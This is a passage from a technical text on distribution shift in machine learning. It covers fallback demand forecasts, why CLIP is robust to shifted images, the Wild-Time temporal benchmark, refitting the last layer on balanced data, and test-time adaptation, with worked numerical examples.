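An obvious fallback for forecasting electricity demand is a rule that uses only past demand. It adjusts to a change in level within days, but it ignores the weather, and ignoring it can cause larger errors than outdated coefficients do. In the 2021 competition, such a rule had an average error of 14.6 megawatts, compared with 22.7 for the fixed additive model. During the first month of the French lockdown, a similar rule had an error of 3,248 megawatts, compared with 2,961 for the fixed model. In the energy crisis, the two had about the same error.

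Switching to the rule unnecessarily increases error even more. Before the lockdown, the rule's error in France was three times that of the additive model. An engineer who switched at every detected shift would often incur this larger error.

A weighted combination of the original and corrected forecasts avoids a single decision to switch. Wang and colleagues found that including the original forecasts lowered the error before the lockdown from 654 to 623 megawatts, and raised it only from 1,074 to 1,086 during the lockdown. But the weights depend on recent outcomes, so a company that learns its outcomes a year late has to choose the fallback in advance, using tests on earlier disruptions if it has records of any.

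## Image classifiers trained on very broad data

In several of these cases, retraining failed because the training records covered too few conditions. The French forecasts relied on seven years of one country's demand, and the Boston mortality models relied on one hospital. More varied data might have prevented these failures, and a broad enough collection might leave hardly any conditions uncovered. Image classification is a good test of this idea because the web supplies hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and the relation between image and label mostly stays the same, since a sketch of a cat still shows a cat.

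Before 2021, researchers usually trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures, mostly photographs, in 1,000 classes. They then tested the classifiers on other pictures of the same kinds of objects. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the original procedure. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles against unusual backgrounds.

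In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. One network converts an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training makes each image's numbers more similar to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, users only have to name the categories. They write a sentence such as "a photo of a cat" for each category, and CLIP picks the sentence whose numbers are most similar to the image's. This way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard older network, without using any of ImageNet's training images.

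CLIP also lost less accuracy when the pictures changed. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models trained on ImageNet lost 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost 6. CLIP's losses on many other shifts were also much smaller than those of earlier models.

### Effective robustness

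A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs is usually more accurate on shifted ones too. To separate robustness from general accuracy, researchers fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is the amount by which it exceeds this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

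If standard models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically reach 63% on ImageNetV2, a new model with 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

A model can get worse even as the gap between its two accuracies shrinks. Replacing half of a standard model's answers with random guesses halves the gap, but lowers the accuracies on both sets, to about 37.5% and 31.5%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted images compared with the original model. In this example it is −31.5 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures, and none of the 204 models in that study had large values of both.

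### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its training images, its use of captions, its loss function and the prompts that users write. Fang and colleagues tested separately whether each difference explained CLIP's effective robustness. Earlier work had ruled out the number of training images alone, because training on a random subset of the same dataset changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

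One test of the effect of captions used the original titles, descriptions and tags recovered from Flickr for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. Some models learned from this text and others from the usual class labels, using the same pictures. Both groups followed roughly the same trend under shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

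In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from a broader dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. They first trained a network on the pictures alone. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, which gave labels for 11% of the pictures, and trained the network to predict those labels. The table compares this network with a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

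| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures, then labels from word matches | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, so the captions did little for robustness beyond making labels easy to collect. Three methods with loss functions related to CLIP's gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet pictures. Changing the prompts altered accuracy considerably, but it increased effective robustness by no more than mixing in random guesses would.

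Fang and colleagues conclude that greater diversity in the training images caused nearly all of the gain. Their experiments support this well but leave open which kind of diversity matters. A model might recognise drawings of cats because it learned from varied photographs what makes a cat recognisable in any style, or because its training data included many drawings of cats. The first explanation would support the optimistic view that broad training data protects a model against conditions missing from that data.

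### Mixing web sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding variety by combining collections also combines their strengths. They used pictures and captions from six sources: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, Shutterstock and two general web collections, one of them LAION. No source was best on every shift. For example, Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

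Models trained on half Flickr and half LAION pictures had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. Using all 30 million pictures from both sources instead of 15 million did not change this. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave the same intermediate result, so a developer can estimate a mixture's robustness before training on it.

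A simple theoretical model explains the pattern. Each source teaches a linear rule for telling two classes apart, which one can picture as a direction. The accuracy on a test set is approximately

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(k \cos a)$$

where $a$ is the angle between the learned rule and the rule that suits the test set, $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, and $k$ grows with the square root of the number of training images. More images from the same source raise $k$ for both test sets but leave the angles unchanged. Robustness therefore depends on the ratio of the two cosines, assuming that the test sets are equally difficult.

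Suppose the rule for photographs points at 0° and the rule for sketches points at 60°. Training on source A gives a rule at 0°, training on source B gives one at 30°, and $k$ is 1 for either source alone. Training on an equal mixture gives a rule at 15°, with a slightly smaller $k$ per image because the two rules partly cancel.

| Training images | Photographs | Sketches | Ratio of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
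| All of A | 84% | 69% | 0.50 |
| All of B | 81% | 81% | 1.00 |
| Half of A and half of B | 82% | 75% | 0.73 |
| All of A and B | 91% | 83% | 0.73 |

With a fixed training budget, replacing half of B with pictures from A lowers the accuracy on sketches from 81% to 75%. If the budget is large enough to train on all the pictures, adding A to B raises the accuracy on sketches to 83%, even though the ratio falls. Effective robustness is lower in this case because the extra pictures improve accuracy on photographs more than accuracy on sketches, not because they do harm.

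Nguyen and colleagues advise developers to test each source of pictures separately and take more from the better ones. Their largest training sets had about 30 million pictures, compared with OpenAI's 400 million. They expect the pattern to hold at larger scales because effective robustness hardly depends on the number of pictures from a given source.

### Removing the renditions

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CLIP can recognise drawings without having trained on any. Some of the same researchers had earlier removed training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, about 11 million, were renditions of some kind.

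For the new study, they labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. They set the confidence threshold so that 98% of accepted labels were correct on a validation sample. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, such as ordinary photographs in ImageNet-R.

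They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million pictures each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. The missing renditions account for the difference. The filter had also removed ambiguous pictures, such as collages, but the second model was trained without those too, and it was as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample.

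The model still learned something about drawings from natural photographs, since its 17.8% accuracy is well above guessing. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. For shifts between kinds of photographs, such as ObjectNet's unusual angles, the model trained without renditions was as robust as one trained on unfiltered LAION data. The study did not test whether it would still be as robust if photographs taken from unusual angles were also removed from the training set.

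Broad training data thus help mainly by including conditions that narrower data would miss. At least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION pictures are renditions, so the training data overlap with a test set of sketches, much as a temperature record with a few hot days overlaps with a hot summer. Broad data can cover a shift in thousands of pixels, even one that the developers didn't foresee, but only if somebody has already drawn or photographed the new condition and put the picture on the web.

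The loss of accuracy on renditions stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist with larger sets. But larger sets contain more rare styles, so in practice fewer conditions remain unseen. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were generally no more robust than standard models except on natural shifts.

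### Training on the past and testing on the future

Data collected from the web cannot include images or text produced after it was collected. Yao, Choi and colleagues built *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of six tasks in which models train on earlier years and predict later ones. In one task, a model learns to classify gender from American school yearbook portraits taken before 1970 and is tested on later portraits. The others use satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of research preprints.

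The next table gives accuracy in percent, except for deaths, where it gives AUROC × 100. "Invariance" is the best result among three of the methods Guo and colleagues compared on hospital records. "In time order" means updating the model on each training period in turn, from oldest to newest.

| Task | Ordinary, same years | Ordinary, later years | Invariance, later years | In time order, later years |
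|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 63.4 |
| News headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| Preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 42.3 | 50.3 |

The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, about 15% of the starting values. Yao and colleagues chose datasets in which accuracy clearly declined, so the benchmark can't show how common such declines are.

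The three invariance methods beat ordinary training in only four of 18 comparisons. Three of those four were for predicting deaths in hospital, one for each method. That result is uncertain because the AUROC of ordinary training on this task had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs, while the largest gain was 5 points. The table also favours the invariance methods by showing only the best of the three for each task.

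Updating in time order helped most with preprint titles, where the newest records were a better guide to later ones. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase once typical of computer security and later common in machine learning. The same words came to indicate a different category, which is a relation shift, and nobody could have predicted it from older titles, however many they had. For satellite images, performance fell by almost 10 points with the same kind of updating, perhaps because the model lost what it had learned from earlier years.

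Accuracy didn't always fall steadily with time. The yearbook models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, so a later period can resemble the training data more than an earlier one. These tests used smaller, more specialised models than CLIP. A broadly trained model might lose less accuracy on the portraits, but its training data would still contain no examples of styles or meanings that emerged later.

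### Refitting the last layer

When a broad model fails in a new setting, an engineer can often keep most of it and refit only the last layer. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 input values, which the network might reduce to 512 internal features. The last layer computes a weighted sum of these features for each class, so refitting it on new labelled images means estimating 512 weights per class instead of many millions across the network. The pretrained model of patient records at Stanford worked in the same way, with 800 features.

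The new images should be balanced so that misleading cues no longer predict the label. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from camels, and 95% of its training pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand. An internal feature that reflects the background therefore indicates the right animal in 95% of those pictures, while one that reflects the animal's shape is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the most accurate rule follows the background whenever the features disagree.

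| Last layer fitted on | Usual background | Unusual background | Training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Balanced pictures | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In a balanced sample, half of the cows stand on sand and half of the camels on grass. The background then carries no information about the animal, so the refitted layer gives it no weight. Accuracy rises from 0% to 85% on unusual backgrounds but falls by 10 percentage points on the original mixture, so refitting makes sense only if the engineer expects that mixture to change.

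Zhai (2025) warns in *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on how models learn general features, that reweighting the original pictures to balance them usually does not work as expected under distribution shift. One reason is that a large network can fit every training picture perfectly, and multiplying an error of zero by a weight changes nothing. New pictures avoid this problem because the network has not already fitted them.

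Refitting fails if the internal features don't contain the necessary information. If the network had never learned to distinguish the animals' shapes, no new weights on its features could recover the difference. The engineer also has to know which cue to balance. A sample balanced for grass and sand doesn't protect against a watermark that appears only on the camel pictures. Giving weight to only a few features reduces this risk if those features stay stable, as in the theorem on rules that use few features.

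Finding the pictures can also take a lot of work. A balanced sample of 400 needs 200 pictures of animals on unusual backgrounds. If such pictures make up 5% of the supply, the engineer has to look through about 4,000 to find them. With only 400 pictures for 512 weights, the engineer would need a penalty on the weights, as hospitals with few local patients did.

Adjusting the whole network would let it learn new features but risk catastrophic forgetting. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which effective robustness declined almost steadily as models were trained further on a particular task.

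### Adapting to unlabelled images

Sometimes the engineer has new images but no labels for them. Test-time adaptation changes a few quantities in the network using only these images. One version relies on batch normalization, which many image networks use to standardize each internal feature:

$$z = \frac{h - \mu}{s}$$

Here $h$ is the feature's value, and $\mu$ and $s$ are its mean and standard deviation, for which the network normally uses the values computed during training. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a new camera halves all its values. A picture that used to give $h = 12$, or $z = 1$, now gives $h = 6$, which is $z = -2$ with the old statistics. The new images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and using these restores $z$ to 1. The correction needs only two numbers per internal feature, even though the camera may have changed every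 pixel.

The same correction causes errors when the mix of classes changes instead of the camera. Suppose the feature averages 12 for cats and 8 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the network classifies an image as a cat when $z$ is positive. Training used equal numbers of cats and dogs, so the cut-off was at 10, and the network recognised 98% of cats. If 90% of the new images show cats, the mean rises to 11.6 and the cut-off moves with it. The network then recognises only 66% of the cats, although the cat pictures are no different from those in training. Matching internal features across hospital periods had a similar weakness when the outcome became more common.

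Small batches are another problem, because the mean of four images still varies half as much as a single image does. CLIP models built on transformers usually standardize each image separately, so they have no stored averages to replace.

A second version adjusts the scale and offset that the network applies after standardizing. Without labels, it can't reduce the number of errors directly, so it reduces the entropy of the predictions:

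$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Two probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Minimizing it therefore makes the model more confident. This helps if the model's uncertain guesses are mostly right, because the adjustment moves the features of similar images towards the right side of the boundary.

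If most of the guesses are wrong, the adjustment strengthens the errors. The model can also reach zero entropy by giving every image the same label with complete confidence. Confidence was similarly misleading for the business records after the pandemic began. An engineer can limit the damage by making only small adjustments and checking some labelled images before using the adapted model, but after a relation shift only labelled images can help.
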